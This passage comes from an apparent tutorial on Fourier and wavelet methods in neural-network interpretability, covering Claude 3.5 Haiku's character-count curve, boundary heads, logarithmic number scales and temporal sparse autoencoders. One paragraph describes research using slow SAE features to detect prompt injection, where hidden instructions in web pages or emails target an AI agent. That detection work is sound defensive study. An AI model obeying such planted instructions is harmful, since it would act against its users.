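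The usual repair is to multiply the sequence by a window, a smooth bump that fades it out at both ends. With the window $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\cos(2\pi n/8)$, the two nearest frequencies hold 96% of the power instead of 82%. But the window also spreads out waves that were already clean. The one-cycle cosine in the table now needs five coefficients instead of two, including a constant term it didn't have. *Fourier windowing*, course notes from Lafayette College, warns of this false low frequency. A window also weakens the first and last items, which in a list of years are the oldest and the most recent.

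Detrending, which subtracts the best-fitting straight line before the transform, works better on the ramp and leaves nothing, because the ramp is itself a straight line. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers has a similar effect, because its linear component captures the trend and its circles don't need to. But the trend may be what the researcher wants to study. If a researcher detrends number vectors and then finds only periodic structure, this isn't evidence against a linear trend, because detrending would have removed it.

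Aliasing comes from sampling too sparsely, and no later processing can undo it. A wave with nine cycles, sampled at eight evenly spaced points, gives exactly the same values as a wave with one cycle. If a researcher records a model's activations only for every tenth year (1700, 1710, 1720), a pattern that depends on the last digit of the year looks constant, and one that repeats every 11 years seems to repeat every 110.

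### The Gibbs phenomenon

Researchers usually keep only the strongest few waves, and at a sudden change this produces ripples. If we keep the constant term and the slowest pair of waves from the step, the eight values become

$$0.75,\ 1.10,\ 1.10,\ 0.75,\ 0.25,\ -0.10,\ -0.10,\ 0.25.$$

The flat top now bulges above 1 and the flat bottom dips below 0. For a step in a continuous variable, adding more waves makes the ripples narrower and pushes them towards the edge, but the overshoot settles at about 9% of the jump, which is called the Gibbs phenomenon. Fading out the high frequencies instead of cutting them off removes most of the ripple but leaves a blunter edge.

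Ripples around a sharp change are called ringing. In the step example, the researcher causes them by discarding waves. A network's own vectors can also have ringing if the network represents sharp distinctions in few dimensions. The best evidence for this comes from a model counting characters.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its place in a line

Source code, emails and old text files often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line breaks, a language model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the usual width, and the length of the next word. It receives none of these directly, because its input is a sequence of token IDs, which are arbitrary numbers that don't encode length.

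In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. They stripped the line breaks from a collection of prose and put them back at widths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted the correct breaks with high probability.

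A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. As with the years, a probe can fit this well even if the model doesn't represent the counts along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 residual stream over all tokens with the same count, which gave one vector for each of 150 counts. It took six principal components to account for 95% of the variance in these vectors, whereas one would account for nearly all of it if they lay on a line. In the first three components, the vectors form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and the other three add further twists.

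The team had begun with one-dimensional probes and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

A crosscoder, a learned dictionary related to the SAE, had ten million features, ten of which responded to the character count, each over a limited range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so most counts activated two features at once. Rebuilding the 150 average vectors from these ten features alone reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Place cells in the brain show a similar pattern, each firing when an animal is in one part of its surroundings.

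Two interventions show that the model uses these dimensions. Removing the leading components at one early layer greatly increased the prediction error where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. The second, more precise intervention used a sentence that had reached 42 characters, where the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. The researchers subtracted the average vector for the true character count and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens in three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

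The curve summarizes averages, and individual tokens scatter around it. Probes trained to pick one of the 150 counts had a typical error of 5 characters.

Several attention heads build the curve together. Each important head in the first layer contributes something close to a straight line, and the sum of these lines is curved. A head estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters each, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five first-layer heads together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97.

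This account led to a test that edited the input text instead of the activations. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum sentence drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Of 180 two-character strings tested, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters.

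### Why the curve ripples

The average vectors for nearby counts are similar. As the gap between two counts grows, the similarity between their vectors falls below zero, then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues explain this ringing as the result of truncating a Fourier series.

A model might need to represent each count with a vector that is similar to those of neighbouring counts and perpendicular to the rest. It could do this exactly with 150 dimensions. With fewer, the best approximation keeps the leading eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, which are waves if the counts lie on a ring. In that case, keeping only the top few removes the high frequencies from a sharp peak in similarity, and ripples appear beside it.

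Eight items on a ring are enough to show the effect. Neighbours have a similarity of 1/4, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are $1 + \tfrac12\cos(\pi k/4)$, so the largest belong to the constant wave and the two slowest sine-cosine pairs. We keep those five dimensions and rescale the vectors to length 1.

| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
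| Intended similarity | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity in five dimensions | 1 | 0.55 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.13 |

The peak has widened, and items on opposite sides of the ring now resemble each other slightly. In superposition terms, this is interference between features that share too few dimensions.

The researchers also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracted to its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled by the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with two rings in the similarity plot, so the effect doesn't depend on having computed eigenvectors. Sharper peaks should also ring more. Haiku's representation of the count becomes sharper over the first few layers, and the ringing increases as predicted.

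The paper calls the rippled curve optimal, meaning optimal for the similarity that the researchers assumed. They didn't retrain Haiku with more or fewer dimensions to see whether the ripples changed. Smoothness alone also produces waves, as in the example of calendar years, but the two cases differ in where the similarity comes from. Karkada and colleagues could trace the curve for calendar years to how often years appear together in text. No word in a passage gives the number of characters so far, so the model has to compute that count before it can arrange it on a curve.

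### Sliding one curve along another

The model has a second curve for the line width, which it computes at the line-break tokens. To detect that the end of the line is near, it has to compare the two curves, and it does this with what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads.

An attention head scores every earlier token and copies more information from tokens with higher scores. If $x$ is the current token's vector and $y$ is the earlier token's vector, the score is $x^\top M y$, where the matrix $M$ comes from the head's weights. A boundary head must produce a high score when the count is slightly below the width, whether the width is 50 or 120.

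This is impossible if both quantities lie on straight lines. With $x = n\,u$ for the count $n$ and $y = w\,u'$ for the width $w$, the score is proportional to $nw$, so for a given width it rises or falls steadily with the count instead of peaking when the count is near the width.

With waves it is easy. For each frequency $k$ that the layout keeps, let the vector $v(n)$ contain the pair

$$a_k\Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k n}{N},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k n}{N}\Big).$$

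Increasing $n$ by $s$ rotates this pair through the angle $2\pi ks/N$, which doesn't depend on $n$. A single matrix $R_s$ that performs all these rotations therefore moves every point $s$ places along the curve, so $R_s v(n) = v(n+s)$. If a head's weights apply $R_s$ to the count, its score is

$$v(w)^\top R_s\, v(n) = \sum_k a_k^2 \cos\tfrac{2\pi k (w-n-s)}{N},$$

which is largest when $n = w - s$. The head responds $s$ characters before the end of the line for every width. A layout like this needn't join count 1 to count 150 either. It can use a ring with $N$ larger than 150, so that the counts fill only part of it.

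The simulated points had ripples, but in general no linear map slides such a curve along itself, so ripples alone don't make this possible. The researchers showed separately that Haiku's curve can slide, by passing the directions for widths and counts through the weights of actual heads. A boundary head matched each width to a slightly smaller count, while a random head from the same layer did not.

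One boundary head gives nearly the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so it isn't enough by itself. Haiku has sets of about three, each with a different offset. One head's output changes most when 10 to 20 characters remain, and another's when 5 to 15 remain. Their outputs add up to a curve that separates all the values, and two principal components account for 92% of its variance.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranked a token that should precede a line break above one that shouldn't 91% of the time. The decision is a step, which the model can produce by applying a threshold to a sum instead of building it from waves.

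### Where the waves stop fitting

The rotation is exact only if the curve looks the same everywhere, and in Haiku it doesn't. The ten count features respond to wider ranges as the count grows, so shift symmetry fails, and two counts that differ by five are easier to distinguish at the start of a line than at the end.

Fourier components explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain as much as any set of that size can. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the widening. Waves are a good approximation here, and the heads can work with an approximate slide, particularly because several heads with different offsets contribute. But a fixed set of waves has the same resolution along the whole line, whereas Haiku's resolution falls along it. Wavelets, which come in several widths, are one way to describe this decline.

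### Open models and other counts

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of the analysis on models that anyone can download, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Model family mattered more than size. GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, predicted 19.7% of the line breaks, while Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% and the Gemma 2 models 71–78%. T-Tech suspect that differences in training text explain the gap.

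| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The models generally had smooth curves where the probes did well, and SAE features with hill-shaped responses, such as one in Llama that peaked near 62 characters. Together, the features' peaks covered almost the whole line. The curves were simpler than Haiku's, though, with most of the variance in three dimensions, and no tested model had its best layer among the first two. The last column describes only averages. Gemma 3's average vectors, for example, are almost entirely three-dimensional, but the count is hard to recover from individual tokens. T-Tech didn't intervene on the models, so the replication doesn't show whether they use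 the curves.

They also measured how fast the curve turns in the first two components, and found a period of about 155 characters in the three best models. This isn't evidence of a 155-character cycle, because an arch like the one for years also turns most of the way round, which gives a period close to the length of the data. GPT-2 had a fitted period of 177 characters even though it was bad at the task. Wrapping the same text at 75 characters would show whether the period depends on the model or on the range of counts.

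Results for other ordered quantities are mixed. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples for the row and column numbers of tables. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. For bracket depth and table columns, one component held over 90% of the variance between averages. Bassi and Tomar count this as a replication of the curve, but it looks more like a different result, since Haiku's curve needed six components. For brackets in the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 had its own direction and depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so the component mostly separates text inside brackets from text outside them.

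The averages for indentation needed two or three components. Qwen's attention heads changed the distances between indentation levels far more than Gemma's did but kept the levels in order, which is closer to what Haiku's boundary heads do. The averages for the size of numbers needed four or five components and followed no clear order. Bassi and Tomar suggest that a simple layout appears when a single token reveals the value, but this is a guess based on four tasks. Their interventions measured only whether a probe could still read the value, not whether the model's predictions changed.

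### Logarithmic scales

Human and animal perception of quantities also shows widening ranges. Weber's law holds that the smallest noticeable difference is a fixed fraction of the quantity, so 10 and 12 are about as easy to tell apart as 100 and 120.

If each feature's range is proportional to its centre, all the ranges have equal width on a logarithmic axis. The similarity between counts $m$ and $n$ then depends only on $\log m - \log n$, so shift symmetry returns. Waves in $\log n$ fit this layout, but rotating them multiplies the count instead of adding to it. A fully logarithmic layout would suit line breaking badly. A head that responded 10% before the end of the line would allow 5 characters at width 50 and 15 at width 150, while an eight-letter word takes up eight characters on any line. The study of Haiku reports that the ranges widen but doesn't fit a law to the widening, so it isn't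 clear how close the count features come to a logarithmic layout.

There is more evidence for written numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the distances between model vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83–88% of the variance in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14–32%. The logarithmic scale also fitted better for durations and lengths in Llama and Mistral, and a linear scale was never the best fit.

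*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) is compatible with a logarithmic scale despite its title, because its linear probes predict $\log_2 x$, a target chosen for numerical stability. The probes in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also predict $\log_2 x$. Probes are also weak evidence about spacing in general. Cacioli fitted a probe to 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions and found a perfect fit at every layer.

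Whether a model appears to space numbers evenly or logarithmically can depend on how the spacing is measured. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) took numbers near successive powers of ten and measured the factor by which the gaps between them grew in the model. Even spacing gives a factor of 10 and logarithmic spacing a factor of 1. Along the first principal component, the factor was between 0.5 and 1.4 in six models. Along a direction chosen to covary with the number itself, it ranged from 1.15 to almost 15. In Mistral and Pythia, random strings of letters were also laid out largely in order of length, so the apparent number line may partly reflect the numeral's length. Cacioli separated the effects of numerical size and length, and found that the logarithm accounted for 55–63% of the variance in distance and the number of digits for 8–15%.

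One explanation is that models space numbers further apart when those numbers are more common in text. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of the number $n$ falls roughly as $n^{-0.77}$. If spacing were proportional to frequency, a number's position would grow as $n^{0.23}$. The best-fitting exponent in the models was about 0.01, which is nearly logarithmic, so frequency predicts some compression, but less than the models show.

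A logarithmic scale doesn't rule out the periodic digit patterns from earlier experiments. Every number above 15 in Cacioli's list is a multiple of ten, so a wave of period 10 has the same value at all of them. This aliasing would hide most of the last-digit structure, however strong it was. Cacioli planned to search for periodic patterns only if the other models fitted badly, and never ran the search. The model also may not use the logarithmic scale. Pushing Llama's vectors along the size direction in layer 5 changed its comparisons of two quantities about four times as much as random pushes did, but in layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2.

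The shape also varies with the concept. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that digits and size adjectives lie roughly along a line in a pretrained model, each in its own subspace, while months do not fit a line well.

### Waves or local features

Haiku's count has two descriptions, as a curve in six dimensions and as ten features that each cover part of the line. A plain circle shows how both can be correct. Place a point on it at angle $\theta$. Two coordinates, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, describe it fully, and both are almost always non-zero. Now place six features at intervals of 60°, and let the feature at angle $\theta_j$ have the activation

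$$f_j(\theta) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(\theta-\theta_j) - \tfrac12\big).$$

Each feature is active within 60° of its centre, so at most two are active at once. The sum of the feature directions, weighted by these activations, points within 3° of $\theta$. Its length varies between 0.50 and 0.63, so the rebuilt circle has slight bumps, much like the kinks in Haiku's curve.

The step from features to waves is linear, because the wave coordinates are a weighted sum of the feature activations. The step from waves back to features needs the ReLU, since no linear function of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ is zero over most of the circle and positive on the rest. The two descriptions are interchangeable as long as the features reconstruct the curve accurately. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* finds that real SAEs often mix this kind of tiling with atoms that span the whole curve,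 which makes the match between the descriptions harder to see.

A boundary head is simpler to describe with the curve, where it is one rotation. In terms of features, it is a grid of weights between every width feature and every count feature, and the common offset is hard to spot. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of this description a complexity tax. But drawing the curve requires knowing to sort by character count, and the features revealed that. The features also handle widening ranges without correction, because they don't need to have equal widths.

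Dictionaries of different sizes found features with very similar ranges in Haiku, including the widening, perhaps because the start of the line provides a fixed point. This suggests that the division into ten is less arbitrary than the starting point of the six features on the circle. Some features also carried information beyond the count. Three of them covered roughly the same 20 to 45 characters, but one was active at all line widths, another mainly on wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line. A curve of averages indexed by the count alone does not distinguish the three.

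## Filter banks and wavelets: separating activity by scale and location

Fourier waves span a whole axis, while each of Haiku's count features covers only one stretch of it. Filter banks and wavelets are a compromise that splits a signal into parts, each with a rough frequency and a rough location. This seems to suit text, where a noun may last one token, a clause ten, and a topic a thousand.

### Splitting a sequence and rebuilding it

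A filter replaces each value in a sequence with a weighted sum of nearby values. A low-pass filter, such as a moving average, keeps slow changes and removes fast ones, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. A filter bank applies several filters to the same sequence. Two filters produce twice as many values as the original sequence, so a two-filter bank then downsamples by keeping every second output of each filter.

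Downsampling causes aliasing, because a wave that advances by $\omega$ radians per step now looks the same as one that advances by $\omega+\pi$. To rebuild the sequence, the bank puts zeros in the gaps, passes each set of outputs through another filter and adds the results. Suppose the low-pass and high-pass filters multiply a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $H_L(\omega)$ and $H_H(\omega)$, and the rebuilding filters multiply it by $G_L(\omega)$ and $G_H(\omega)$. The bank rebuilds every sequence perfectly if, for all $\omega$,

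$$G_L(\omega)H_L(\omega) + G_H(\omega)H_H(\omega) = 2,$$
$$G_L(\omega)H_L(\omega+\pi) + G_H(\omega)H_H(\omega+\pi) = 0.$$

The first equation ensures that every wave comes back at its original strength, with the 2 compensating for the discarded outputs. The second ensures that the aliases from the two filters cancel, so the filters can overlap a good deal in frequency.

The simplest example is the Haar pair, which takes the scaled sum and difference of each pair of neighbours:

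$$a_i = \frac{x_{2i}+x_{2i+1}}{\sqrt2}, \qquad d_i = \frac{x_{2i}-x_{2i+1}}{\sqrt2}.$$

Adding and subtracting these recovers the original values: $x_{2i} = (a_i+d_i)/\sqrt2$ and $x_{2i+1} = (a_i-d_i)/\sqrt2$. At frequency $\omega$, $|H_L|^2 = 1+\cos\omega$ and $|H_H|^2 = 1-\cos\omega$. The rebuilding filters are reversed copies of the originals, so the sum in the first condition is $|H_L|^2 + |H_H|^2$, which equals 2 at every frequency.

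### The Haar wavelet on eight points

Applying the Haar pair again to the sums from each round gives the Haar wavelet transform. For the step 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, the first round gives four zero differences and the sums $\sqrt2, \sqrt2, 0, 0$. The second round gives two zero differences and the sums 2 and 0. The last round gives a difference of $\sqrt2$ and a sum of $\sqrt2$, so two non-zero coefficients describe the whole step.

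A spike at the first point produces one non-zero difference in each round (0.71, 0.5 and 0.35) and a final sum of 0.35, so it has four non-zero Haar coefficients. On a sequence of $N$ points, where $N$ is a power of two, representing a spike takes $1+\log_2 N$ Haar coefficients but $N$ Fourier coefficients.

| Sequence | Non-zero DFT coefficients | Non-zero Haar coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle of a cosine | 2 | 7 |
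| Half-and-half step | 5 | 2 |
| Spike | 8 | 4 |
| Ramp from 0 to 7 | 8 | 8 |

Neither transform handles the ramp well, although its Haar differences are equal within each round. Some smoother wavelets give coefficients of zero on a straight line, except near the ends.

### Precision in frequency and in location

The finest Haar differences locate a change to within two points but hardly distinguish one fast wave from another. The coarsest difference compares the two halves of the sequence, so it responds mainly to slow changes and locates them only roughly.

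No filter avoids this trade-off. To tell a wave of period 10 from one of period 11, one has to follow them until they drift out of step, and they take 110 tokens to differ by a full cycle. In general, if $\Delta t$ is a filter's spread in location and $\Delta\omega$ its spread in frequency (both measured as standard deviations), then

$$\Delta t\,\Delta\omega \ge \tfrac12.$$

A Gabor function, a wave that fades out under a bell-shaped curve, reaches this limit. Wavelets are stretched and shifted copies of one short wave, so the narrow copies locate fast changes precisely and the wide copies measure low frequencies precisely. Haiku's count features are only partly wavelet-like, because the narrow ones are all near the start of the line, whereas a wavelet transform has every width at every location.

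### Oriented filters and curve detectors

The first-layer filters of an image network are easy to inspect because each one multiplies a small patch of pixels. In AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, many of the 96 first-layer filters are patches of stripes, with various angles and widths, that fade out at the edges. Others are blobs of colour. The striped filters resemble Gabor functions, as do the filters that sparse coding learns from natural images.

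Later layers combine these filters. In earlier work on InceptionV1, Cammarata and others studied a family of neurons that detect curves. When they rotated a synthetic curve, one neuron's activation fell as its neighbour's rose, so together the neurons cover every orientation. A curve detector has positive weights from edge detectors whose angles turn along the curve, and negative weights from edge detectors at conflicting angles.

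Stéphane Mallat's work on the scattering transform (2012) suggests why networks might start with wavelets. A classifier should give nearly the same answer when an object moves or bends slightly. Shifting an image doesn't change the size of its Fourier coefficients, but stretching it by 1% changes every frequency by 1%. At high frequencies, that is enough to move the energy to a different coefficient. Wavelets with higher central frequencies respond to a wider range of frequencies, so a 1% change stays mostly within that range.

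The transform first filters an image $x$ with a wavelet $\psi_1$ of one scale and orientation. Taking the absolute value removes the rapid oscillation and leaves its envelope, and averaging the envelope over a region with a smooth bump $\phi$ makes the result insensitive to small shifts. Averaging loses detail, so the transform also filters the envelope with a second wavelet before averaging. With $*$ for filtering, the outputs are

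$$|x*\psi_1|*\phi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big||x*\psi_1|*\psi_2\big|*\phi.$$

Mallat proved that a small deformation of the image changes these outputs by an amount at most proportional to the size of the deformation. The filters are fixed in advance, so they need no training.

The scattering transform filters one envelope at a time, whereas a learned filter sums many channels, which is how edge detectors combine into a curve detector. Learned networks also usually use ReLU with adjustable thresholds instead of the absolute value, and their filters need not cover all scales evenly. Fixed wavelets can still replace early layers. Oyallon and others built image classifiers that began with a scattering transform and learned only the later layers, with accuracy comparable to that of a standard 18-layer network.

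A dictionary can also record where a pattern occurs. An ordinary SAE gives each atom one coefficient per input. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, instead give each atom $c$ a map of coefficients $z_c$ and rebuild the input as

$$\hat x = \mathcal F^{-1}\Big(\sum_c W_c \cdot \mathcal F z_c\Big),$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform. Multiplying Fourier coefficients is equivalent to sliding a filter across the map, so each atom is a filter that the model stores by frequency. The encoder keeps the few maps with the most energy, and then only the largest entries within each.

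Tolooshams and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data built from five known filters. It found where each filter had been used, even when they sampled the data more finely than in training. A convolutional SAE, which stores its filters as fixed grids of values, failed at the finer resolution. Their experiments used images and synthetic signals, so applying the method to a language model's activations is still a proposal. That application would assume that a concept has the same shape wherever it appears, which is more plausible for an edge in a photograph than for an argument in an essay.

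### Frequency bands along the token axis

In *Language Through a Prism*, Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) treated each neuron's activations across a passage as a signal. They studied BERT, a 2018 transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Their tool was the discrete cosine transform (DCT):

$$f_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\Big[\frac{\pi}{N}\Big(n+\tfrac12\Big)k\Big].$$

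The discrete cosine transform (DCT) treats the sequence as if its mirror image followed it, so there is no jump from the last value back to the first. The 512 frequencies were divided into five bands. The coefficients outside one band were set to zero, the result was transformed back, and linear probes were trained on the filtered vectors.

| Band | DCT index $k$ | Period in tokens | Intended scale |
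|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130–511 | 2–8 | word |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 8–30 | clause |
| Mid | 9–33 | 31–114 | sentence |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 128–512 | paragraph |
| Low | 0–1 | 1,024 or constant | document |

The periods in the table follow from the formula, in which wave $k$ takes $2N/k$ tokens to complete a cycle. Tamkin and colleagues list periods about a quarter as long, including 1–2 tokens for the high band, but a wave sampled once per token can't have a period below 2 tokens. The scale names are therefore only loose labels.

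The high band was best for identifying parts of speech, the middle band for classifying utterances in a dialogue (as apologies or hedges, for example), and the low band for identifying the topic of a document. *Spectral Probing* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) repeated the tests for parts of speech and topics. The high band alone gave 90.7% accuracy on parts of speech, compared with 95.8% for unfiltered vectors. For topics, the low band gave 71.2% and the unfiltered vectors 41.3%.

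When only the two lowest frequencies are kept, each token's vector is close to an average over the whole document, so the topic probe has evidence from hundreds of tokens. The probe's improvement from 41.3% to 71.2% therefore shows that BERT's vectors jointly identify the topic, but not that each vector alone holds a clean topic signal.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also replaced the five bands with a learned weight between 0 and 1 for each frequency. For parts of speech, the learned weights were higher for high frequencies but kept some lower ones, and accuracy rose to 95.9%. They then extended the method to seven tasks in six languages, using a multilingual BERT. Filters for identifying grammatical relations between words gave more weight to the mid-high frequencies, while those for sentiment and topic kept mostly low ones. The filters for any two languages overlapped by 94–98%, even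 those for Japanese and English.

Tamkin and colleagues also added a prism layer to BERT that divides the model's final activation vector into five groups of coordinates and restricts each group to one frequency band. After further training, topic accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 32.2% for a BERT trained equally long without the layer. Dialogue accuracy was also higher (54.0% versus 47.1%), but part-of-speech accuracy was lower (94.4% versus 95.9%). The low-frequency group alone reached 45.1% accuracy on topics and 16.8% on parts of speech, while the high-frequency group reached 5.3% and 84.1%. When 100 consecutive tokens were hidden, the prism model assigned higher probabilities to the missing words, so it was using distant context more.

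This approach doesn't transfer directly to models that predict the next token. Each DCT coefficient depends on the whole passage, so filtering would let later tokens influence earlier positions and reveal the tokens the model is supposed to predict.

### Dictionaries that include time

A signal is stationary if its statistics are the same at every position. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the activations of two language models are not stationary. The correlation between the activation vectors of two tokens a fixed distance apart depends on where the tokens are in the text, and the vectors occupy more dimensions as the passage goes on. Neither effect appeared in stationary surrogate data. The preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in a token's vector.

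An SAE's training objective sums an error and a sparsity penalty that are computed separately for each token. Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that the codes at different tokens are independent and equally sparse. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into a predictable part, which an attention layer builds from earlier tokens, and a sparse code for what is new.

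To compare the methods, they applied a Fourier transform along the token axis and split the activations into slow and fast halves with equal energy. They then scored how closely each code matched each half, from 0 to 1. Standard SAE codes scored 0.35–0.37 with the slow half and 0.54 with the fast half. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the new code scored 0.19 and 0.75. This measure is coarse for activations whose statistics change over the passage, because it uses the same cut-off throughout.

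In stories, the predictable code was similar for tokens within the same event and changed at event boundaries. The evidence that models use this code is weaker. In a task where a model infers a network of words from a random walk through it, replacing one word's predictable component with another's changed the model's predictions as expected for only four of nine words. In a late layer of Llama, the new code accounted for most of the reconstruction, so the split may work better in middle layers.

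In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserve 20% of an SAE's features for slowly changing content and train them to have similar activations on adjacent tokens. Features that never changed would trivially meet this objective, so the training also pushes apart the codes of tokens from different passages. In Gemma 2 2B, the reserved features had a roughness score of 0.10 and the rest 0.15. The whole dictionary scored 0.13, the same as one standard SAE, so the method mainly separates slowly changing features from faster ones.

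Replacing the contrast between passages with a plain penalty on change lowered accuracy at identifying a passage's subject by 7 percentage points in the smaller model, Pythia-160m. Comparing each token with a random earlier token instead of its neighbour raised accuracy at identifying which passage a token came from by 11 points, but lowered accuracy at identifying its part of speech by 10. The timescale of the comparison therefore affects what the dictionary learns.

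Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature learn its own timescale. If $a_t$ is a feature's sparse activation at token $t$, and $\lambda$ is the persistence it has learned (between 0 and 1), the decoder uses a running state that weights older activations less and less:

$$s_t = (1-\lambda)\big(a_t + \lambda a_{t-1} + \lambda^2 a_{t-2} + \dots\big).$$

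This is one of the simplest low-pass filters, and it uses only the current token and earlier ones. It leaves a constant signal unchanged and multiplies the fastest possible wave by $(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, that factor is 5%, and the state halves every 6.6 tokens when no new activations arrive. The maximum $\lambda$, 0.999, gives a half-life of 693 tokens, although the training passages were 256 tokens long.

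Training gave most features short timescales and a small group long ones. Reconstruction was about as good as with standard SAEs. The slowest 1% of features held nearly as much information about a passage's subject as features chosen with the help of subject labels. The slow features fired relatively often at punctuation and conjunctions, and their individual activations were harder for a judge model to explain than those of the fast features.

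Luo and colleagues also tested whether slow features help to detect prompt injection, where a web page or email contains hidden instructions for an AI agent. They fed recorded agent sessions to Gemma 2 2B and trained a probe at the end of the suspicious text. The fast features worked better than the slow ones at that point, but the slow features retained more of the signal up to 350 tokens later, partly because the filter carries old activations forward. Pushing Gemma's activations along the slow features' directions changed its judgement of whether an injection had occurred. The test doesn't show that these directions affect the agent's behaviour, because the agent was a different model.

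Averaging over a whole turn of a conversation is a more drastic low-pass filter. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) train an SAE on these averaged activation vectors. In one example, a chatbot wrongly says that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the strongest features of a per-token SAE covered only digits and numerical reasoning. The researchers chose their examples to illustrate the contrast, but an LLM judge also found that turn-averaged features described turns more completely.

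They chose averaging because conceptual features in ordinary SAEs often fire at scattered positions instead of staying on. This scattered firing is evidence against rewarding similar activations on neighbouring tokens. A running state like that of Luo and colleagues allows for it, because the state stays smooth even when the activations feeding it are intermittent.

### Rotary position frequencies

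Many transformers have frequencies built into their attention. A head compares a query vector from the current token $i$ with a key vector from an earlier token $j$. Rotary position encoding splits both into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair in proportion to the token's position. The score then depends on position only through the distance between the tokens:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = \sum_m \big(q_i^{(m)}\big)^\top R\big((j-i)g_m\big)\,k_j^{(m)}, \qquad g_m = \theta^{-2(m-1)/d},$$

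where $R$ is a rotation by the given angle, $d$ is the length of the query and $\theta$ is typically 10,000. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token, so it repeats about every 6.3 tokens. The slowest takes roughly 60,000 tokens.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows that attention scores need not fade with distance under rotary positional encodings, although such fading is a common explanation for the method's success. For any query and any distance, there is a key whose score is highest at exactly that distance, and for random queries and keys the average score is zero at every distance.

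In Gemma 7B, the low-frequency pairs generally had the largest queries and keys, so they could affect the score most. The exceptions included two first-layer heads that used high frequencies to attend by position, for example to the previous token. Such a head can use the same key for every token and a query rotated by one step, so that the query and key line up only when the key is one token back. The head needs several frequencies for the same reason the modular addition network does. With the fastest pair alone, a token six places further back would score 96% as high as the previous token.

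Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow pairs carry meaning, because their angles barely change over short distances. But over a long context, even slow rotations add up and can spoil a match. Removing some of the lowest frequencies improved the performance of models with 2 billion parameters.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) made the distinction precise in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. A head acts positionally if swapping earlier tokens leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if the scores move with the tokens. They proved that a head can do both only if it gives every earlier token the same score. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families, symbolic behaviour was associated with low frequencies and positional behaviour with moderately high ones. The highest frequencies mostly produced nearly uniform attention, which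 differs somewhat from what Barbero and colleagues saw in individual heads of Gemma 7B.

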